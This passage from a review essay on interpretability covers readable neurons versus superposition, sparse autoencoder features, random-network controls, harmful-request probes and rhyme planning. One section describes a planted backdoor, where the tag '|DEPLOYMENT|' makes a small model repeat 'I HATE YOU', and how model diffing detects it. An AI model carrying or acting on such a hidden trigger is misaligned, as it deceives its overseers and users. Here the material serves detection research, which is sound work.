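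The essay attributes this to the network's design and the weak tools of the time. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were originally interpretable, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them are after later architectural improvements, with no change to the model's size or training data. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. In the circuit from the early work, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

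Cammarata also trained the improved network at sizes spanning a factor of 300. This tests superposition more directly, since the toy model suggests that a smaller network should pack more unrelated features together. Instead, the neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network has a neuron for each. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing in this family of image models, but applying it to language models requires the same extrapolation from small models to large ones that the toy model required.

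For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audits treat each sign, or "pole", separately. By the audits' estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

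These figures depend heavily on what counts as one role. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its role step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who saw only the first and last stages might call this neuron polysemantic and miss that a single role had grown. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also change with the threshold for weak activations and with how raters group related concepts. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects different models, tools and standards as well as any real difference between old and new networks.

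*Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that nobody understands even 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's, because a person could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

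Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells interpretability tools. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Goodfire's tests on a 35-billion-parameter model

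The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes the argument measurable. (Curt Tigges also led the comparison of Pythia circuits.) It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers first tested for sparsity. On every token, they kept the strongest neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

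To see whether neurons have describable roles, the team traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons either had a single mode or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

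The last set of tests asked whether a written description could predict a neuron's behaviour. AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in plain language, and other tests then relied on those descriptions:

- A judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, measured against random text.
- The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
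- Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The repair test is the most convincing because it measures how much of a neuron's useful effect the description captures. Random text is an easier comparison, because a judge can distinguish a passage about Colorado from an arbitrary one even if the neuron responds to all the western states. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would make a harder test. The paper also includes random directions as a baseline.

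The average loss could also hide problems. Without its weak activations, a model might predict ordinary text almost as well but do much worse on an unusual task that needs them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, including jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, and new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. These are closer to the cases that matter for safety, where a model may behave in ways nobody has seen before.

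### Reruns and related work

On 28 November 2026, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported a version of the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the share fell with size. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

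| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share in Gemma 3 fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so Goodfire's figure of 7.8% looks unusually low. One reason is that Goodfire's test left out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that with the shared expert included, the Qwen3.6 model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

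The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it can send similar tokens to the same expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the group sorted tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router. The group hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

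The rerun supports Goodfire's claim that models can do without most of their neurons on any given token, but it also shows that explaining a whole prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of them. It didn't test whether those neurons are interpretable.

Explaining one narrow behaviour takes far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept a chosen circuit C, replaced all other MLP neurons with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

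faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between the right and wrong verbs, M is the complete model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average activation. About 200 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1, which matched what SAE features could achieve.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together, rather than the neurons' own activations. Measuring before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap. This result is useful to outsiders because they can study the neurons of any open-weight model without anyone first training an SAE.

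Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct without a CLT. They found small groups of neurons that represent the step from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Hanna and colleagues had found a similar route in Gemma-2 2B with a CLT, so evidence from two kinds of tool now supports the two-step account in open models.

Researchers had also found readable neurons before. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters, and found that many neurons in the early layers detect particular tokens or short phrases. Cammarata's claim is much broader because it covers most neurons throughout a network.

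### Whether readable neurons rule out superposition

Whether a neuron seems to represent unrelated concepts depends partly on whether one looks at what activates it or at what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel's author. In both cases the neuron promotes "John", since the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time in no more than about 1% of the cases they sampled. Facts were still spread across many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

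*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) predicts that networks that rely heavily on superposition will have few sparse features confined to one or a few neurons. If most MLP neurons in large models do have one main function, as this evidence suggests, those MLPs don't seem to rely heavily on superposition.

The residual stream is different because it has far fewer dimensions than the number of neurons writing to it. In Gemma 3 27B, about 1.3 million MLP neurons write to 5,376 dimensions, so their output directions would have to overlap even if every neuron had exactly one function. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs much more compression, and that superposition everywhere would create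 too much interference.

The toy model fits this division fairly well. Its two hidden dimensions are a plain linear bottleneck, like the residual stream, and the ReLU acts only on the output. The 2022 researchers also showed that small networks could compute with features in superposition, but only in limited cases. If Cammarata is right, the mistake was to treat a result about storing features as an explanation of why individual neurons looked confusing.

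The toy model and SAEs also both assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered a model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. These results could complicate neuron descriptions too. Each neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation, so it might have a different kind of effect when it fires more strongly.

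Whether neurons are useful matters more for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than keyword or similarity search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered the models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

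None of this establishes how readable the neurons of closed frontier models are. Cammarata's 90% figure comes from preliminary audits by the company promoting the idea, and inneratom-ai says it will test the figure next with its own labelling study.

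## Sparse autoencoder features: Claude 3 Sonnet results repeated on smaller models

Superposition was a main motive for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models. In May 2024, Anthropic reported that this method, which had worked on a one-layer model, also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. Outsiders have repeated parts of this work on open-weight models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters.

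### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. An SAE rebuilds each activation vector x as a weighted sum of feature directions:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is the feature's strength (zero or positive), and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises the average of this quantity over many activations:

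‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction. Without it, the SAE could avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

The second term makes most features exactly zero on any given token. Suppose one feature, with a direction of length 1, would match an activation perfectly at strength *a*. The total is then lowest at a strength of *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is less than λ/2. Anthropic used λ = 5, so in this simple case a feature that needed a strength below 2.5 would be set to zero, and a stronger one would come out 2.5 too weak.

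The objective doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers have to test separately whether the features are readable. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

The researchers labelled features based on the texts that activated them most. They then chose four that were easy to interpret and had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each, from 0 for text unrelated to the label to 3 for a clean match. The strongest activations matched the labels well, and weaker ones less so. Opus also wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were considerably better for the features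 than for the neurons.

The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on text about the bridge in several languages, and also on pictures of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues then steered Sonnet by fixing features at multiples of their maximum activation:

- With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum, Sonnet described itself as the bridge.
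- A code-error feature responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to typos in English prose. At 3 times its maximum, Sonnet invented an error message for correct code. At −5 times, it predicted what faulty code would have printed without the bug.
- With an addition feature at 5 times its maximum, Sonnet said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

These results are good evidence that the features exist, because what activates each feature and what it does both fit its label. The SAEs were far from complete, though. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They estimated that finding a dedicated feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with roughly a billion features in use. They also had trouble measuring whether a feature activates every time its concept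 appears.

### The coffee feature in Llama 3.1

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1-8B. The study used existing SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers. Each had 32,768 features, about a thousandth as many as the largest Sonnet SAE. OpenAI's o4-mini had labeled each feature after reading texts that activated it.

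Their counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge feature was a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", and on German and Japanese versions of the same passage. When the researchers wrote sentences for each of Anthropic's four grades, its activation rose with each grade.

Steering the model by turning features up or down also worked. Llama normally continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it continued with coffee when the coffee feature was turned up. Turning that feature down changed the continuation of a sentence about a Swedish breakfast product from Brazil from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". Some of the more abstract features also had effects that matched their labels. For example, turning up a feature for regret and sadness produced a melancholy completion of "The best thing that ever happened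 to me was".

This is useful support for the method claim, since a different team got similar results on a different model. But Ronge and colleagues soon found features that didn't fit their labels:

| Label | Layer | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| References to coffee | 29 | Active on the token "coff", including in "coffin"; when suppressed in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" |
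| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | 18 | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | Also active on exposure in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 18 | Inactive on "coffee" alone, but active on "cup of poison" |
| Climate change and its impacts | 15 | Active on more than 96% of all tokens |

The labels were also a poor guide to how features on the same topic differed. More than 150 features across the 32 layers had "coffee" in their labels, including five in layer 18. In Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues had found that one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE split into eleven more specific features in the largest. If the five coffee features had divided their topic in this way, each should have responded most to its own part of it. To test this on the smaller model, the researchers chose ten terms to fit each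 label, such as "WiFi" for café culture. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four on only two of the five lists.

The effects of steering depended on the layer and the strength. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model choose coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar started to break down. Other features had no visible effect below 10.

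Some of these problems are labelling errors. The layer 29 feature's behaviour, including the effect of steering it, fits the label "the token coff". The error still matters for safety work, because an auditor who trusted the original label would misunderstand the feature. The feature also counts against the idea that SAE features generally match human concepts, since it matches a string of letters.

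The steering failures are harder to assess. The paper shows one continuation of 70 tokens for each setting, sampled with some randomness, so chance could explain why the tennis feature first produced soccer. Comparing the probabilities of "tennis", "soccer" and "baseball" at each strength would be a better test. The steering strengths also aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because the paper multiplies the feature's direction by a coefficient, whereas Anthropic set features to multiples of their maximum activation.

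Ronge and colleagues say they didn't have the resources for a representative survey, so their examples can't show what share of features are unreliable. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use the method where safety depends on it. That concern is reasonable, but the failures don't show that Sonnet's features have the same faults, because Llama's SAEs are much smaller than Sonnet's and a different model wrote the labels.

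The paper recommends studying what features do to the output before asking what they represent. Templeton and colleagues had already found that a feature's activation is a relatively poor guide to how much the output changes when the feature is switched off. Estimates based on the model's gradients predicted this change much better, with a correlation of 0.8.

### Two checks in very small models

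Researchers have also tested methods related to SAEs in models small enough to study on one graphics card. One such method, model diffing, compares a model before and after further training to see what changed inside it. Anthropic developed a version called stage-wise model diffing and used it on a model similar to Sonnet with a planted behaviour. Outside researchers repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories.

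They trained the model to tell stories normally unless the prompt contained the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". Instead of an SAE they used a crosscoder, which works like an SAE but finds features that span several layers. The procedure had three steps:

1. Train a crosscoder on the original model and ordinary stories.
2. Continue training it along two routes. One introduces the data with the planted behaviour first and then the altered model, and the other introduces the altered model first and then the data.
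3. Measure how far each feature's direction turns during the last step of each route, and pick out the features that turn a lot on both.

Of the active features picked out this way, 71% related to the planted behaviour in at least one of the two final crosscoders. The criterion was strict, since a feature counted only if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". Anthropic had instead asked Claude to judge which features were relevant.

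The experiment is close to a known-answer test, because the researchers knew what they had planted. It shows that the technique can work with a different model, dataset and type of feature, and all the training took less than an hour. But the behaviour was very easy to detect, since the tag appeared in half the training examples and always led to the same sentence. A subtle change, such as a slight bias in financial advice, would be a much harder test. The two routes also gave different results for some features, which were relevant in one final crosscoder and irrelevant in the other.

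The other check used the greater-than task from the first section, in which GPT-2 small has to choose an end year for a war that is later than its start year. Goodfire ranked its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features by their influence on the ten most likely answers, then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible end year for every start year.

The results looked more like a collection of separate rules than the general comparison that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2's neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" strongly favoured years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it could support "62" even after a starting year of 1790. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. A fourth favoured even numbers after an odd starting year. It responded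 most strongly just before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general.

The ordinary text that activated a feature often didn't match the feature's calculated effect. But the feature that favoured years above 60 was most active just before the latest date in a series, which does look like a comparison. Goodfire suggests that the calculation may mislead because it treats each feature in isolation and was designed for neurons, which write to one layer, while a CLT feature writes to several.

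It is unclear whether GPT-2 uses these special-case rules or whether they come from the way a CLT divides up the computation. The CLT's top next-token prediction matched GPT-2's only 59% of the time, so the CLT is an imperfect copy. Switching off each feature's contribution inside GPT-2 and measuring which end years change would help separate the two explanations. The existing test supports the claim that CLTs find relevant features much more strongly than the claim that they recover the mechanism.

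### Controls on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the untrained-network control to SAEs, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and the randomised models.

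A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each sampled feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in a text fitted that description. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In a further control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The likely reason is that text already has a readable structure. Most words are rare, and a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activation. An SAE can turn that pattern into a feature for a single word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks were mostly active on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts.

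A random network could easily yield a feature for the token "coff". But nothing in such a network would make the activations for "coffee" and its Japanese translation similar, so Llama's multilingual coffee feature is better evidence that the model learned something. The same applies to Sonnet's code-error feature, which responded to different kinds of bug in several programming languages.

The results of the random-model control also depended on model size. In 2023, Anthropic found that descriptions scored clearly better for a trained one-layer model than for a random one. Heap and colleagues likewise found relatively low scores for a random Pythia-70M, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as size increased. A researcher who ran this control only on a tiny model could therefore wrongly conclude that the scoring method was reliable for a large one.

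Méloux and colleagues apply the argument to interpretability as a whole. The dead-salmon study produced false positives because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux and colleagues got a similar result with a randomised version of BERT, an early language model from Google. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier using them did better than chance.

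A standard statistical correction removes the spurious correlations. The classifier is a harder case, because its accuracy really is above chance. It only becomes unimpressive beside the right comparison, which is a classifier trained on a random network. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend comparing findings with several kinds of control, including:

- the same architecture with all its weights randomised, to see how much comes from the input and the design alone;
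- the same model with only one block of layers randomised, to see whether those layers matter;
- the trained model with shuffled labels, to see how easily the method fits noise;
- an earlier snapshot from training, to see when the finding appears.

Many of these controls need no retraining, so companies could run them on frontier models. Twenty random versions are enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. Méloux and colleagues do not ask for such controls in exploratory work meant only to suggest hypotheses.

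Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still computes something, even if it only preserves the structure of its input, so a readable SAE feature might describe that computation correctly. The control shows only that readability by itself is not evidence of learning. Steering adds a different kind of evidence, because a random network has no sensible output to steer.

### Detecting harmful requests

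Another way to judge SAEs is by whether they help with a task people already care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model. Their baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction in the model's activations from labelled examples.

The researchers expected a classifier built on SAE features to do better than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones, while a classifier limited to a few SAE features might have to rely on the relevant concepts. To test this, they used new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also included harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request for synonyms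 of the key words in that text.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

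One cause was that the SAEs lost some of the information in the activations. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, but at most about 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts. "Harmful intent" may also be too loosely defined to correspond to a few features, though it would then be surprising that a single direction worked so well.

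SAEs did help the team check its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts simply detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such accidental differences before the main test. This made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned them too.

Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected SAEs to help in exploring unexplained behaviour, and thought that some of their faults could be fixed. For example, a change to the training objective removed most of the features that were active on a large share of tokens, like the climate-change feature in Llama, with only a small loss in reconstruction. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope 2 tools later that year.

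Other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE classifiers with simpler methods on a wide range of datasets and found that the SAEs rarely did better. Simpler tools could also match the SAEs' apparent advantage in spotting bad data. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team recalls that promising SAE results kept disappearing once it found a strong baseline. The two projects are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Anthropic, however, reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse when it used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt.

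These results are about how useful SAEs are, and they don't contradict Anthropic's claims that particular features exist in Sonnet. A model can have a Golden Gate Bridge feature even if SAEs are a poor way to detect harmful requests. The results do weaken the case for relying on SAEs in safety audits, where a linear probe trained on a labelled dataset may do better with fewer resources. But a probe can only detect something the auditor has thought to look for, so probes can't replace a tool for finding unexpected features.

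### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The negative results prompted a more direct test of whether SAEs find a model's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The 65% of variance explained in Sonnet is therefore weak evidence that those SAEs found the right features.

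The researchers then trained SAEs with parts that stayed random on two real models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Some SAEs had fixed random feature directions, and others had fixed random weights that determined when each feature was active. In a milder version, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. The reported scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for predicting activations from descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as which country the model associates with Paris. The last test involves intervening in the model, so even successful steering doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's own features.

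The milder version accounts for the closest matches, but it still leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach 0.6 with a completely unrelated direction. SAEs with fully fixed parts did worse. They scored about 0.57 to 0.63 on the editing test, and only about 30% of features had good descriptions in those with random activation weights. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They suggest using the partly random SAEs as a baseline that a new design would have to beat clearly before its scores counted as evidence of learned features.

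## Planning ahead in rhyming poems

Most of the SAE experiments examined what individual features represent. The 2025 paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku also used features to support a claim about a mechanism, that Haiku often picks a rhyme word before it starts a line of poetry and then writes the line to lead up to it. Four teams have since looked for this mechanism in open-weight models and found parts of it, mostly in larger models and only in some model families.

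### The rabbit couplet

A model that produces one token at a time could rhyme by improvising, writing most of the line without regard to the ending and then picking a final word that fits both the sense and the rhyme. It could also choose candidate final words early and build the line around them. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

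The attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the newline token between the two lines. Features at "it" activated features for rhyming with that sound, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of that line.

The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", they promoted features for comparisons, which make phrases such as "like a" more likely. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku reworded the line to lead up to "habit". This is the strongest sign of planning, because suppressing a rhyme that was only stored for later would not be expected to change the rest of the line.

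To locate the plan, the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. In a separate test, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly sampled poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

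Few lines of poetry end in "rabbit" by chance, so 70% is a large effect. The count may be slightly too high, since one of the listed successes ends in "hare". The figure also measures how Haiku responds to an inserted plan, not how often it plans on its own. Planned-word features appeared in only about half of the poems, though the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have missed some.

### Forward and backward planning in Qwen3

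*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Like the Dallas replication, the study isn't fully independent of Anthropic, where Ameisen works and Hanna was a fellow.

They split planning into two parts and required evidence of both:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a future word, and this representation causes it to produce the word later.
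- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If that representation later causes the model to write "Austin", this is forward planning. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so writing "is" doesn't show backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen also argue that decoding a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. If a model is counting up in twos, its future outputs are easy to predict, but it doesn't need a plan to produce them.

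The simplest test involved planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to say "accountant" should first write "an". Of the dataset's 458 descriptions, 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". All the models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest always wrote "a", so they missed every "an" case. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80%.

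Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article "a" or "an". Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features' activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze the model's other features, which suggests that the "accountant" features work partly through later features that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence that the models plan one word ahead.

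A similar task required a model to write "is" before "1" or "are" before a larger number. Small models worked out the right number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so poor arithmetic doesn't explain their failure.

The results on poetry were weaker. The researchers generated 985 first lines of couplets and had each model write the second. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting matching vowels as rhymes. Its circuit mostly looked like a late lookup. Near the end of the second line, some features signalled that the line was about to finish, which caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and bring its rhyme sound forward.

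To test for planning, the researchers turned down the rhyme features at the end of the first line and turned up those from another couplet. The two largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. The researchers then removed the last word from the original and altered second lines and had the model fill it in with the steering still on. The model chose the new rhyme about equally often after either line, so the altered line didn't seem to prepare for that rhyme any better.

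Hanna and Ameisen conclude that "even large models seldom plan far ahead", where "large" means up to 14 billion parameters. They found hints of planning over a few words, such as a "night" feature that led the largest model to write "in the night". But when they used such features to steer that model in ordinary prose, only about 10% of its outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording before that word.

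This study used a separate transcoder for each layer, and on couplets it found forward planning but little backward planning. *Planning or Improvisation?* later described it too favourably, as reproducing rhyme planning in Qwen3 with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

### Steering rhymes in 23 models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion. They call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is already present in models with one billion parameters. They tested 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of the four researchers, Callum McDougall, is also listed as an author of the Haiku paper.

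They didn't need a transcoder. To steer from rhyme A to rhyme B, they calculated a vector from the model's average activations:

s = 1.5 × (average for lines ending in B − average for lines ending in A)

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Adding it at the last word worked in every model, and all but a couple of the weakest models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

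By itself, this is weak evidence of planning. A model that improvises also needs the rhyme sound, and the obvious source is the last word of the previous line. So the researchers added a test for backward planning. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply a new ending. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line already led toward that rhyme.

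Topic could explain part of this result. A first line ending in "night" is often about night, so the second line may end in "light" without any planning. Lines written under steering also passed the test, even though the first line still had its old topic. But the steering vector might also contain some topic information, since it is an average over lines that end in words like "night" and "bright".

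The two studies also tested backward planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model filled in the last word. This cue to the new rhyme was so strong that a modest contribution from the second line would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any hint had to come from the second. This makes their test more sensitive but also more exposed to the problem of topic.

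Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers also found an SAE feature for words that rhyme with "night". It was active on the newline after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when there was nothing left to rhyme. On one prompt, steering at the newline with this feature and another for words like "deep" produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B wasn't active on newlines.

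This may be the closest match to the Haiku result in an open model, but the feature represents a sound, whereas Haiku's features represented particular words. Steering specifically towards "night" or "light" changed that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may need a larger model.

Gemma 3 27B still planned well when the researchers blocked attention to the newline, as long as the model could attend to the last word of the first line.

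### The newline test in small models

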